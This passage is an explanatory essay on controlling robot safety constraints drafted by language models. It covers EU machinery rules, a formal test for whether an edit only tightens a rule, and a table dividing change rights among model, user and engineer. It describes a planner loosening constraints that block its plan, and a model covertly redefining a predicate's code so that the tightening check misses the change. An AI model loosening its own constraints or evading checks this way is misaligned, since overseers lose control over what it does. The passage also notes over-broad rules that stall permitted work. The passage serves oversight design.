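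The EU's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, as adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The regulation also requires a record of the safety software versions installed after the machine goes on sale.

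The regulation doesn't mention language models that write constraints. A monitor that receives new constraints from a model during operation could plausibly count as self-evolving. It is less clear whether a fixed rule that a model drafted and an engineer approved would count.

### Who may add, loosen or remove a constraint

There is a good argument for letting the model change constraints itself. A rule such as o1's ban on all pouring would stop a robot from watering plants until somebody corrected the rule, and a robot that waits for permission too often isn't very useful. Human approval may also add little safety, since people in the flag game readily approved bad specifications.

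The argument against letting a planner loosen constraints is that it will usually try to do so when a constraint has just blocked its plan. If the planner has misunderstood the task, or a user has manipulated it, the blocked plan may be what the constraint should prevent. A constraint that is too weak is also hard to notice, because it raises no alarm.

Adding a constraint carries less risk. Let S be the executions that the specification permits now, G the acceptable ones, and A those that the new constraint permits. The new specification permits only S ∩ A, so it can't create any new misses:

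(S ∩ A) ∖ G ⊆ S ∖ G

Constraints that the language model adds can cause false alarms, and stopping a robot can itself be dangerous, so these constraints should expire when the task ends.

Software can check whether an edit only tightens a rule. If φ is the old formula and φ′ the new one, the edit is a tightening when no trace satisfies:

φ′ ∧ ¬φ

Reducing the permitted tilt of a pan from 15 to 10 degrees passes this test, but raising it to 20 fails. A system can use the test to let a model tighten rules freely and send every other change to a person. One reasonable division would be:

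| Change | Model | User | Safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a temporary constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loosen a preference, such as which cup to use | Propose | Yes | Yes |
| Loosen or remove a safety rule | Propose | Propose | Yes, after testing |
| Change how the software evaluates a predicate | Propose | No | Yes, after testing |

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) recommends that people find the errors in generated specifications and models repair them. In its tests on data analysis, models looking for errors were right about 64% of the time and flagged too many. For a robot, the model could draft the looser rule and an example run that the old rule forbids and the new one permits. The engineer would then decide whether that run is acceptable.

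Some exceptions can't wait for an engineer's approval, such as letting a halted robot turn off a lit stove. An engineer can approve a short list of such actions in advance, and the model can choose from the list but isn't allowed to add to it.

The last row of the table matters because a model can loosen a rule without changing its formula. If it rewrites the code behind "pan_level" so that a 20-degree tilt counts as level, the formula stays the same and the tightening test doesn't detect the change.
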